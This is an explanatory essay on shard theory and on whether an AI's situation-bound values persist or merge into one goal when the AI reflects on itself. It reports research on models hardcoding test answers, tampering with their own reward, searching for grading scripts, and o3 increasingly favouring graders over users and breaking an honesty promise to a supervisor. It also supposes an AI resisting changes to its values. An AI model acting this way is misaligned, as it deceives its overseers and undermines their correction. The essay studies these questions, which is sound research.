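# Shard theory's case that an AI's context-dependent values persist rather than consolidate

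## What it would mean for an AI's values to persist or to consolidate

Shard theory is an account of how learning produces values in people and AI systems. It comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to. In *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays begun in July 2022, Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and colleagues argued that training by reward gives a mind many separate influences on its decisions, each strongest in situations like those that produced it.

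If shard theory is right, an AI comes out of training with many values that depend on the situation. Once it is highly capable and can think about itself, it might keep those values, or they might merge into one consistent goal. Daniel Filan, introducing his interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The difference matters for safety. Developers who manage to train some care for people into an AI, alongside much else, need that care to survive any changes the AI later makes to its own mind, although persistence would also preserve its bad habits.

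### Shards, bids and utility functions

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, an evaluator (often a program) gives the results a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's neural network so that the computations that led to a high reward become more likely to run again. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that, for one common family of training methods, the trained system does not necessarily want reward.

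A *shard* is a set of computations, learned from similar past rewards, that influence decisions in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives a human example. Someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward circuitry fires. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which pushes the person to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby. *Context* means all the inputs that reach a piece of cognition, including the mind's own thoughts, so a memory of the friend could also activate the shard.

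Several shards can be active at once, but a person can carry out only one plan at a time. Pope and Turner call the active shards' influence on which plan is chosen *bidding*. In their best-known example, a baby's juice-shard bids for plans that end in juice. A shard may be little more than a reflex, with no planning of its own, so the theory doesn't need the auction among tiny agents that the word suggests.

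Shard theorists use *value* for any contextual influence on decision-making, whether or not its owner endorses it. A craving that someone resents is a value, and so is her love for her children. On AXRP, Pope said that human values lie partly in which plans occur to people and partly in how people rank those plans. When people consider how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they first think of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her corpse out of the building. Pope also noted that people want to keep some features of their thinking more than others. Someone who hopes to remain a good person may not care about remaining better at Python than at JavaScript, and would happily take a pill that reversed the order. These preferences become important once a mind can edit itself.

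A *utility function* is a fixed rule that scores every outcome. Shard theorists say that values bid for options and vary by context, whereas a utility function grades options and stays constant. Varied behaviour alone does not show which of the two an agent has, because a change in beliefs can also change what an agent does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the example of an agent that learns that a shop has run out of orange juice. The agent now expects less from a trip to the shop but likes juice as much as before. An agent with context-dependent values, by contrast, ranks the same outcomes differently when the situation changes.

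### The price of a changing mind

In *The shard theory of human values* (September 2022), the central essay of the series, Pope and Turner discuss a familiar quirk of human choice. Many people would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but would choose $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365 days. In both cases, waiting one more day earns $5 more.

Suppose such a person discounts the future at a constant rate. Let δ be her daily discount factor, the fraction of its worth that a dollar keeps for each day of delay.

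- She takes $500 today over $505 tomorrow, so 500 > 505δ. Her δ must be below 500/505, about 0.990.
- She takes $505 in 366 days over $500 in 365 days, so 505δ³⁶⁶ > 500δ³⁶⁵. Dividing both sides by δ³⁶⁵ gives 505δ > 500. Her δ must be above 500/505.

The discount factor δ can't be both below and above 500/505, or about 0.990. The contradiction remains even if an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has hundreds. With any utilities u(500) and u(505) in place of the dollar amounts, δ must still be both below and above the same ratio, u(500)/u(505). The impatient choice is also strange on its own. At 0.990 a day, a dollar due in a year is worth less than three cents now, so a person who discounted that steeply would give up next year's $500 for $14 today.

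According to shard theory, the ranking flips as the date approaches because money within reach activates influences that money a year away does not.

A trader could charge her for the flip. Say she holds a voucher for $500, payable in 365 days. She pays the trader one cent to exchange it for a voucher that pays $505 a day later. After a year, the choice is between $500 today and $505 tomorrow, so she pays another cent to swap back, which leaves her with her original voucher and two cents less.

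Perhaps she would see this coming and refuse the first swap. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), allows for this by requiring that the victims pay for something they could have kept for free *even though they knew in advance* what decisions they faced. The story meets his standard if she starts with the $505 voucher and knows that the trader will come back in a year. She knows that she will then pay to swap it for $500 on the spot, and she doesn't want that to happen. So she pays the trader a cent now to stay away, and has paid to keep a voucher that was already hers. A firm resolve to refuse next year would save the cent, but next year she will want to break it.

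### Why a capable AI might tidy its values

Yudkowsky built a general argument on losses like these in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His simplest case is a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to trade mushroom for pineapple, then switches for free to onion and back to mushroom, ending with the original pizza and one penny less.

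His version of the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on choice under risk, is a closer match to the vouchers. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second pair of bets is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that pays nothing on one side. A trader can therefore charge someone with these preferences a penny to change the bet before the flip and another penny to change it back afterwards. This person's ranking reverses as the prize becomes more probable, while the voucher-holder's reverses as the prize comes nearer in time.

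In each case the victim follows what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, one that does strictly worse by the victim's own standards than another available strategy. He concludes that an agent which avoids all such strategies must behave as if it maximised expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by a probability and picking the option with the highest total. He cautions that his demonstrations are not proofs and that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But a powerful AI might go in circles only in ways too subtle for people to notice, and it would then look consistent to them.

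Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, that an AI would have reason to repair weaknesses even if no trader is exploiting them. Markets and natural selection put pressure only on the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but an AI that examines its own structure can look for every possible weakness in advance. It has an incentive to remove them all, as long as the repairs don't take too many resources. He argued that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent with a utility function. An AI also has reason to state its goals explicitly if it expects its later versions to modify themselves. It will want those modifications to serve its present goals, which is hard to ensure while the goals are implicit in a complicated algorithm. Omohundro also observed that a system is often irrational as a whole because its parts conflict,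 even though each part is rational. An AI full of competing shards could easily fit that description.

This is the argument from reflection, where *reflection* means an agent's reasoning about its own values, including whether to keep them. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more pessimistic version in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*. They expect capable AIs to notice their inner conflicts and resolve them by their current preferences, which may already be alien. Early traces of kindness or curiosity could disappear in the process. Curiosity, for instance, is a rough substitute for calculating what a piece of information is worth. An AI that can do the calculation and has no fondness for its curiosity may decide to remove it. The argument therefore goes well beyond a demand for consistency, which a curious agent could meet, and predicts which values will be lost.

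Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, pointed out a serious gap in the exploitation argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Its defenders often cite "coherence theorems" said to prove that agents must maximise expected utility or else fall into dominated strategies, but none of the theorems he examined shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility maximiser exactly when they satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't involve exploitation. One of the axioms requires the agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them, which real preferences can fail to do. A person torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn after someone adds a dollar to the egg, whereas the dollar would have settled the matter if she had been indifferent. Thornley shows that an agent with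 such preferences can protect itself from exploitation by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up by another author, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

So exploitation does not force an AI with many values to rank everything on one scale. Thornley's policy helps the voucher-holder less. It would stop her from paying for the second swap, but only by making her refuse something she strictly prefers at that moment, which his agent never has to do. A weaker version of the argument therefore survives. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, treated inconsistency as pressure on an agent to revise its preferences, with no theorem to guarantee the end point. On her view, the pressure would remain even if an observer found a utility function that happened to fit the agent's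 behaviour (one that gives a bonus to money received on the day of choosing, say), because the agent's actual preferences are what count.

### Three things that might persist

*Consolidation* is the merging of many context-dependent values into one coherent goal or utility function. Whether an AI's values persist through this or any other change involves three questions. The first is whether the AI still cares about the things it cared about after training. The second is how many things it values, since one of them might crowd out the rest. The third is whether the weight of each value changes with the situation, or the AI now trades its values off against each other at fixed rates.

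An AI can keep its original values without keeping their dependence on context, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine an AI tutor that cares about its pupils' progress and their comfort. It gives more weight to progress when it plans next month's lessons, but when it is with a struggling pupil, it gives more weight to comfort and abandons the plan. On reflection, it might settle on one trade-off for both situations, so that it still values both things but their weights no longer shift. It might instead delete its concern for comfort. Or further training might replace both concerns with high ratings and long sessions, each dominant at different times of day. The tutor would then still have several values that vary with the situation, but none of its original ones.

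The exploitation argument concerns only the weights an agent gives its values. In another example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, a net loss of three apples. A consistent exchange rate between the fruits would have prevented this loss, and she could still have liked both. One utility function can cover any number of goods, and Yudkowsky is explicit that the argument does not determine which goods an agent should care about. Reflection could change more than the weights, because an agent that rewrites itself can delete a value as well as reweight it. The predicted "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in general capability that an AI's alignment does not survive, most directly threatens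 *what* the AI values.

Shard theorists give different answers. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) told a story, to which Soares objected, about an AI trained to make diamonds. In the story, the AI's values eventually merge into one stable utility function that still serves several of them, so the merger ends only the shifting of their weights. Pope said in 2023 that he no longer expected a full merger, so the weights could keep shifting too.

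### The main texts, 2022–2023

- 14 July 2022: *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, by Turner and Pope, the first essay of the series
- July 2022: *Reward is not the optimization target*, by Turner
- September 2022: *The shard theory of human values*, by Pope and Turner
- September 2022: *Understanding and avoiding value drift*, by Turner
- October 2022: *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, by Turner
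- 20 February 2023: *There are no coherence theorems*, by Thornley
- 15 June 2023: Filan's interview with Pope on AXRP

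## How training is said to build many situation-bound values

Pope and Turner worked out their theory for people first. *The shard theory of human values* rests on three assumptions about the brain:

- The cortex starts out more or less randomly wired, so genes do not install concepts or desires there.
- The brain learns to predict its own sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. This process, called self-supervised learning, gradually builds a world model, an internal picture of what exists and what causes what.
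- The brain also does reinforcement learning. Circuitry that the genes do specify releases reward in response to simple events, such as the taste of sugar.

The assumption about the cortex has drawn the most criticism. Pope and Turner argue that genes cannot attach a desire to the concept of juice, because each brain forms that concept in a place the genome cannot specify in advance. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that many human values are highly heritable. Turner answers such objections by arguing that a heritable trait need not be hardwired. Mathematical ability is heritable too, and genes could influence it just by affecting how well certain brain regions learn.

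### From a reflex to a juice-shard

A baby begins with little more than reflexes. Suppose it happens to grab a juice pouch and gets some juice in its mouth. It tastes sugar, and its reward circuitry fires. The brain then strengthens the computations that led to the reward, a step called *credit assignment*. After a few repetitions the baby has a subshard (one component of a shard) for grabbing juice when it is in front of the baby.

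Meanwhile the baby's world model comes to include things that are out of sight, so the baby can know there is a pouch behind it. If it turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, the turning gets credit as well, and another subshard forms. Both subshards respond to juice and grew from the same kind of reward, so Pope and Turner treat them as parts of one juice-shard.

Later, once the child can imagine the results of an action before taking it, the shard can influence which whole plans the child chooses. While deciding where to go, the child might remember drinking juice, head for the kitchen and get some. Learning then makes the child more likely to recall that memory at such moments. The child now pursues juice even when it is in another room and takes minutes to get, although the child's genes never specified juice as a goal.

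In this account, credit assignment works on the computations that ran, so at each stage the credit goes to the baby's thoughts about juice. The baby has no concept of reward circuitry, and will want juice for years before learning that sugar triggers reward in the brain.

The same process ties a value to the settings in which it formed. Many people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but would not donate as much as the clothes cost to save a distant child. According to Pope and Turner, people's concern for children formed mostly around children they could see, so the sight of a child in trouble activates it far more strongly than a charity's letter does. The pattern doesn't prove this, since donors may instead doubt that the money will arrive. Pope and Turner also acknowledge that an experiment with pigeons does not fit their account.

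### Why reward might not become the goal

All this would matter much less for AI if training made an AI want reward itself. Reward is available in every training task, so a desire for it would be active everywhere and could override values tied to particular situations, replacing many values with one.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued against expecting training to produce a *reward optimizer*, which he defines as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. For example, someone who prefers the reward signal without the pizza to the pizza without the signal is choosing as a reward optimizer would. The definition concerns choices, so the agent needn't have any explicit idea of reward.

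His argument starts from what reward does to a network. In REINFORCE, a training method from 1992 on which many later ones build, the update to the network's weights θ after an action *a* in a situation *s* is

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the action, and the gradient ∇θ is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The reward *r*, minus a baseline *b*, sets how far to move in that direction, and α scales every step. With a baseline of 0.2, a reward of 1 pushes the network towards the action with a strength of 0.8, and a reward of 0 pushes it away with a strength of 0.2. The reward need not be an input to the network. Turner compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent's cognition, which then guide its actions.

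He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot later learns, correctly, that pressing the button reinforces whatever it has just done. It could seize the button and press it. But training has given it computations that steer towards tidy rooms, and if it trained itself to press the button, it would leave the trash on the floor. Its current values therefore give it a reason to leave the button alone.

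Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This is his response to the common objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it.

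In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO. Model-free methods do not use a model of the world to predict the results of actions.

The limit matters because planning algorithms behave differently, as the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches possible future moves, using a neural network to estimate who is winning. With enough search, the true results of games override the network's mistaken estimates. Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead, because only winning counts and a small, safe lead is enough. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from what its network has learned, and that the whole system need not aim at the reward signal. Branwen regards the network as a shortcut for the search, which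 still aims at reward.

Branwen also argued that a model-free method can train a network that plans. His example is a machine with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left if the levers swap after training. If a network with memory is trained by the same method on levers that sometimes swap, and is shown its past rewards, it learns to track which lever gives the reward. It then changes levers after about five unrewarded pulls, with no further training.

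This shows that model-free training can produce reward-directed behaviour. The network with memory still isn't clearly a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because its only task with the levers is to get reward. Distinguishing a network that pursues reward from one that pursues the task requires a setting in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

### The maze and the moved cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study Turner worked on, was an early attempt to look for several goals inside one trained network. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore earned about the same reward. The study examined what the network did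 when the cheese was somewhere else.

The experiment used about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split. The same network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That is a modest gain, and much of the behaviour remains unexplained.

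The straight-line distance to the cheese, ignoring walls, is more informative than the overall score. It helped to predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. An agent with fixed preferences and a dislike of walking would care about the number of steps instead, since cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. The network's pull towards cheese therefore seems to depend partly on how near the cheese looks, much as the baby's first subshard depends on juice being in view.

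Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. (Each channel is a grid of activity that roughly maps the maze.) They replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The researchers could often send the network to a spot they chose by raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer.

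The edits didn't always work, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking circuits. Still, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced more than one goal, each stronger in some mazes than in others, and researchers could adjust one of them by hand. The network was small, with no language and no concept of reward. A model that has read about reinforcement learning is a harder case for Turner's argument.

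### What Turner withdrew

By 2025, language models were often cheating on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this "reward hacking" had proved him wrong. He replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy a task's scoring, for example by hardcoding the answers a program's tests expect. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that computes it. His 2022 claim was about reward optimization, while almost everything observed since was specification gaming.

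As evidence, Turner cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to game a task and then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering, but Turner acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether models choose ordinary actions because they bring reward. He also does not think that a model's written reasoning can settle that question, because a model that writes "to get higher reward" may mean only "to do well".

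Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments from 2022. He had reasoned that a system could make reward its main goal only if it thought about reward early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. This reasoning fits the baby and the trash robot but not language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, both for this reason and because models may learn the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward and then act accordingly.

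He still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously, and he set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result on a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, the system prefers more reward without the task done to the task done without more reward, in over 70% of cases across diverse tasks.
- The preference came from standard training, with no instruction to maximise reward and no demonstrations of doing so.
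- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

To refute his other prediction, about the cause of the behaviour, researchers would also need to show that the behaviour does not depend on stereotypes about AI, for example by reproducing it in a model that had never read about AI.

### Whether broader training favours reward

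Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who summarised shard theory in December 2022, expected training to undermine Turner's claim. He argued that as developers train AIs on more kinds of task, fewer features correlate with reward in all of them. For example, some goals will not be red, and an agent that likes red objects will then earn less reward than one that aims at reward directly.

Shard theory has a good answer to this version. A context-dependent value only has to lead to high reward in its own context. A liking for tidy rooms can stay inactive while the AI writes a sonnet. A large enough collection of such values could produce high reward on every task, even if no single value matched what was rewarded in every context.

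Broad training has another effect that is harder to answer, which Turner himself noticed in 2022. Each task strengthens its own specialised habits, but all tasks can strengthen the habit of working out what will be rewarded. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, describes this with a mathematical toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the boundary that determines whether it dominates is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This result depends on transfer between tasks, because a habit strengthened in coding gains little from variety if it stays in coding.

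Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

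The basic mechanism is easiest to see in the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

where z̄ is the share of responses that show a trait, and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability, with an average of 1. Say half of a model's responses mention the grader, and training multiplies the probability of those by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share rises from 50% to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a very small artificial learner, using a trait that never earned reward but tended to accompany actions that did. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely following the equation.

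If no response shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread. This is in effect the argument that Turner withdrew. It applies to a learner that never thinks about reward, but a language model starts with some chance of doing so.

### What o3 did when it learned what graders like

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell these goals apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs.

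Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, graders prefer double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If each copy uses the style that graders prefer in its documents, the model is putting graders' preferences ahead of users'. The documents had to put the two in conflict because a model trained only on what graders like may infer that users like it too. To check the test, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right group each time.

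They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. An early copy of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time with the first version and 24% with the second. A late copy did so 87% and 9% of the time. Further training widened the gap between the two versions from 16 percentage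 points to 78.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One null result on a different model does not refute the o3 results, but it is evidence against the idea that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

Neither the o3 study nor the Apollo framework meets Turner's conditions. The framework explains which traits should spread, but does not present a system that prefers reward to its task. The o3 study comes closer because its model went through standard training, but its 87% is not the figure Turner asked for, since breaking the promise completed the task and the model never had to give up the task for reward. In separate tests for reward-seeking, o3 copies took actions directed at the grader in 39–42%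 of cases, well below Turner's 70%. They also searched for grading scripts and read them, but this falls short of tampering with the reward. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

However, the worry about displaced values can hold even if Turner's strict conditions are not met. The late copy of o3 did not need to want reward for its own sake to drop its honesty when it believed the grader preferred a finished task. A concern for graders that grows with training could override other values in the same way on any task that looks graded. Højmark and colleagues note that this concern may depend on context, since a model might think about graders when it writes code but rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary conversation. In shard theory's terms, such a model would have a strong grader-shard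 among its other shards.

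## What reflection would do to those values

Turner's fullest answer to the argument from reflection is *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story that follows an imaginary AI from its first training with diamonds until it permanently settles its own values. Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The plan counts as a success if the AI makes a great many diamonds, even though it kills everyone along the way. He invented many of the details and expects a good number of them to be wrong, so the story has to be judged by the reasoning that links its stages.

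### From a diamond reflex to a guarded value

The AI starts as a large model that has learned about the world by prediction and has imitated people doing tasks. Its developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. At this point the AI doesn't know that anyone is training it, so it can't fake the right behaviour. The simplest change that earns the reward is to connect its existing concept of a diamond to its movements. This produces an early diamond-shard, roughly "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".

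The developers move on to harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess, with a diamond at the end of each. A maze may also strengthen a shard for solving mazes, but every task strengthens the diamond-shard, so it becomes active in most situations. The developers also offer gambles, in which the AI can take two diamonds for certain and a penalty, or a 50% chance of five diamonds and a reward. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so the AI learns to prefer more diamonds in expectation. It also develops a shard for seeking power, which helps with many tasks, and weaker shards for reward and human approval.

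Next, the AI learns to predict itself, because what it will observe depends on what it will do. Turner compares the AI to a person who wants pretzels only when she is near a bag of them. If she doesn't know this about herself, she will wrongly expect to walk past the bag without eating any. The AI learns which situations activate which of its values, and eventually how training changes those values.

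This knowledge gives it a reason to resist *value drift*, a change in what an agent cares about. If a plan would make the AI care less about diamonds, the AI can predict that the plan would lead to fewer diamonds, so its diamond-shard bids against the plan. The AI now has its own alignment problem, because further training could strengthen its power-seeking at the expense of diamonds, or a new setting could activate a different mix of shards. Some shards could also cause a hasty self-modification in their own favour, which Turner calls an "internal coup". But he thinks the AI is better placed to handle these dangers than its developers were. It can inspect its own weights, test an update on an isolated copy of itself, and return to a backup if its values start to shift.

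The argument depends on the AI judging a change to its values by the values it has now. Pope told AXRP that he had informally tested whether language models reason this way. He described a button that would make the model hate humans, and argued that the model should push it because doing so would be a good idea for someone who hates humans. An early OpenAI model agreed. A later one refused but gave the wrong reason, and GPT-4 recognised that the argument confused its future preferences with its present ones. These were one person's questions about imaginary buttons, so they show that the models improved at the reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence of what a model would do with access to its own weights.

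Turner's argument also implies that reflection would favour values that are already strong. The AI's weak concern for human approval would count against plans that erased it, but would seldom decide the outcome.

### The values handshake

By the last stage, the AI has no rivals and can improve itself slowly, but its shards still interfere with each other. In Turner's example, the AI notices some diamonds nearby, which activates a subshard for seeing diamonds. It goes to look at them and misses a time-limited chance to acquire 100 more diamonds elsewhere.

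If it had acquired the remote diamonds first, it could still have looked at the nearby ones afterwards. The subshard for acquiring diamonds would have gained 100 of them, and the one for seeing diamonds would have lost only a little time. This would be what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that helps some parties and harms none. Both subshards therefore have reason to support a self-modification that prevents the mistake. Turner calls this kind of bargain a *values handshake*, in which different values agree on a joint policy that serves each better than conflict would.

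A rule to take expiring offers first would fix this mistake, but a utility function requires a fixed exchange rate, which Alice lacked for her apples and oranges. Suppose the AI will give up ten diamonds for an extra hour of looking at diamonds when it is near them, but will give up an hour of looking for two diamonds when it is far away. If it makes each trade once, it has the same viewing time as before and eight fewer diamonds. With a single rate of five diamonds to the hour, it would refuse both trades. Once it has such a rate for every pair of things it values, and the rates agree with each other, it scores outcomes by the same rule wherever it is.

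Turner's story ends with the shards merged into a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function". "Reflectively stable" means that the AI sees no reason to change the function when it thinks about it, and "globally activated" means that the function applies in every situation. In his account, reflection makes the AI consistent, so its values no longer depend on context, but it still values the several things it valued before, including diamonds, power and winning games.

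He does not expect reflection to leave only one value either. In a note added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* in December 2022, he wrote that the story was not an attempt to get a diamond maximizer. Getting an agent to settle on optimising a single familiar quantity, such as diamonds, seemed to him "extremely hard and anti-natural". The equivalent for a safe AI would be one that really helps people but also has other goals.

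The computer scientist Wei Dai asked Turner whether such an agent would become dangerous once it had a utility function to maximise. Turner replied that the shards choose the function and would reject one with results they dislike. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds would not want a universe filled half with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones, so it would choose another function if it could foresee that result. Dai pointed out that the shards might make a mistake, or that competition might force the AI to become an optimizer before it was ready. The diamond story avoids the second danger by removing all competitors before the handshake, but a real AI might have to reflect in a hurry.

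### What a full merger would cost

Pope once expected a similar outcome. He said on AXRP that he used to think shards would make every trade that benefited them, but had come to believe this would take far too much work. The right weight for a shard depends on the situations the agent will meet. To set the weights, the agent must predict those situations and work out what each shard would favour in them, and poor predictions lead to poor weights.

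The number of situations can grow very quickly. To illustrate (the numbers are not Pope's), suppose each situation is a combination of yes/no features, such as whether a diamond is in view and whether a person is present. Twenty features give 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and forty give about a trillion. An agent that consulted every shard about every combination would soon run out of time, however capable it was.

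But an agent might not have to do this all at once. The AI in the diamond story could notice, without surveying its whole future, that it had missed 100 diamonds. It could wait for conflicts to appear and fix those whose harm outweighs the effort of fixing them. It could also take shortcuts. If each of the forty features raises or lowers a shard's weight by a fixed amount, then forty numbers and a starting value cover all trillion situations. Allowing for an interaction between every pair of features takes only another 780 numbers. The work becomes unmanageable only if the features combine in ways that no shortcut captures. Pope thinks the problem is probably that hard, but he didn't offer a proof.

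Repairs made one at a time can also conflict. Suppose the AI has decided that an hour of looking is worth five diamonds and, on another occasion, that a game is worth two hours of looking. A game is then worth ten diamonds. If it has separately decided that a game is worth twenty, it will trade twenty diamonds for a game, the game for two hours of looking, and those hours for only ten diamonds. It can repair this loop too, but each value it adds creates more exchange rates to reconcile.

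An agent that works this way would probably become consistent where it spends most of its time and stay erratic elsewhere. Turner similarly told Dai that an agent wouldn't want to spend much computation on strange situations it never expects to meet, and that coherence matters most in the future it does expect. So Turner and Pope disagree less than the end of the diamond story suggests.

Pope also objects that a shard's judgments may be worthless outside the situations that trained it, a problem that unlimited computation wouldn't solve. He compares shards to a small classifier, trained on about 200 examples, that can push a language model towards cheerful text. Searching all possible sentences for the one it scores highest would probably produce nonsense. Treating the shards' scores as utilities and maximising them could fail in the same way. People also don't want brain surgery that would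 convince them everything is fine, even though their inner evaluations would then be very high.

Pope therefore describes human values as closer to "negotiated coalitions" than to a single final objective. He adds that any utility function that reproduced a person's values would be enormously complicated. This supports his case less, since a fixed rule can be very complicated and still ignore context.

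### Whether a strong value survives the bargaining

In October 2022, Soares objected that the outcome of reflection depends heavily on how an AI resolves its inner conflicts. Most people care too much about others to kill a hundred thousand of them one by one, yet a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by deciding to care about distant people as much as those in front of her, or by deciding that people in front of her deserve no more concern than she feels for distant ones.

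An observer also can't assume that the most prominent value will win. Soares gives the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After reflection, the unease might be what remains. He saw nothing in Turner's story to show that an AI with many shards, only some of them about diamonds, would settle on diamonds. He later wrote in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (Soares, 2023) that training an AI to care a little about diamonds in some contexts teaches researchers little about building a mind that cleanly pursues a chosen goal. He contrasted such a mind with "a pile of kludges" whose direction depends on chance and on how it happens to reflect.

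Turner replied that if the diamond-shard is strong at the time of the handshake, the AI will reject any utility function it expects to produce no diamonds. He agreed that reflection looks sensitive to details, and said the subject needed more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

He also argued, to explain the mocking example, that to survive reflection a value must be active while the agent reflects, as well as strong in the moment. The pleasure of mockery is largely absent during reflection, while kindness and empathy are present and directly opposed to it, so they can remove it. But values for diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, so an AI that wanted both could divide its resources, perhaps using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

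This is a reasonable defence of the diamond-shard, which is active almost everywhere, but it helps much less with the bomb example. A context-dependent value can strongly affect behaviour and still have little influence when someone reflects on their values. If people's concern for others is strongest face to face, it will be weak when they think about their values in private, which is when they would decide whether to extend or discard it.

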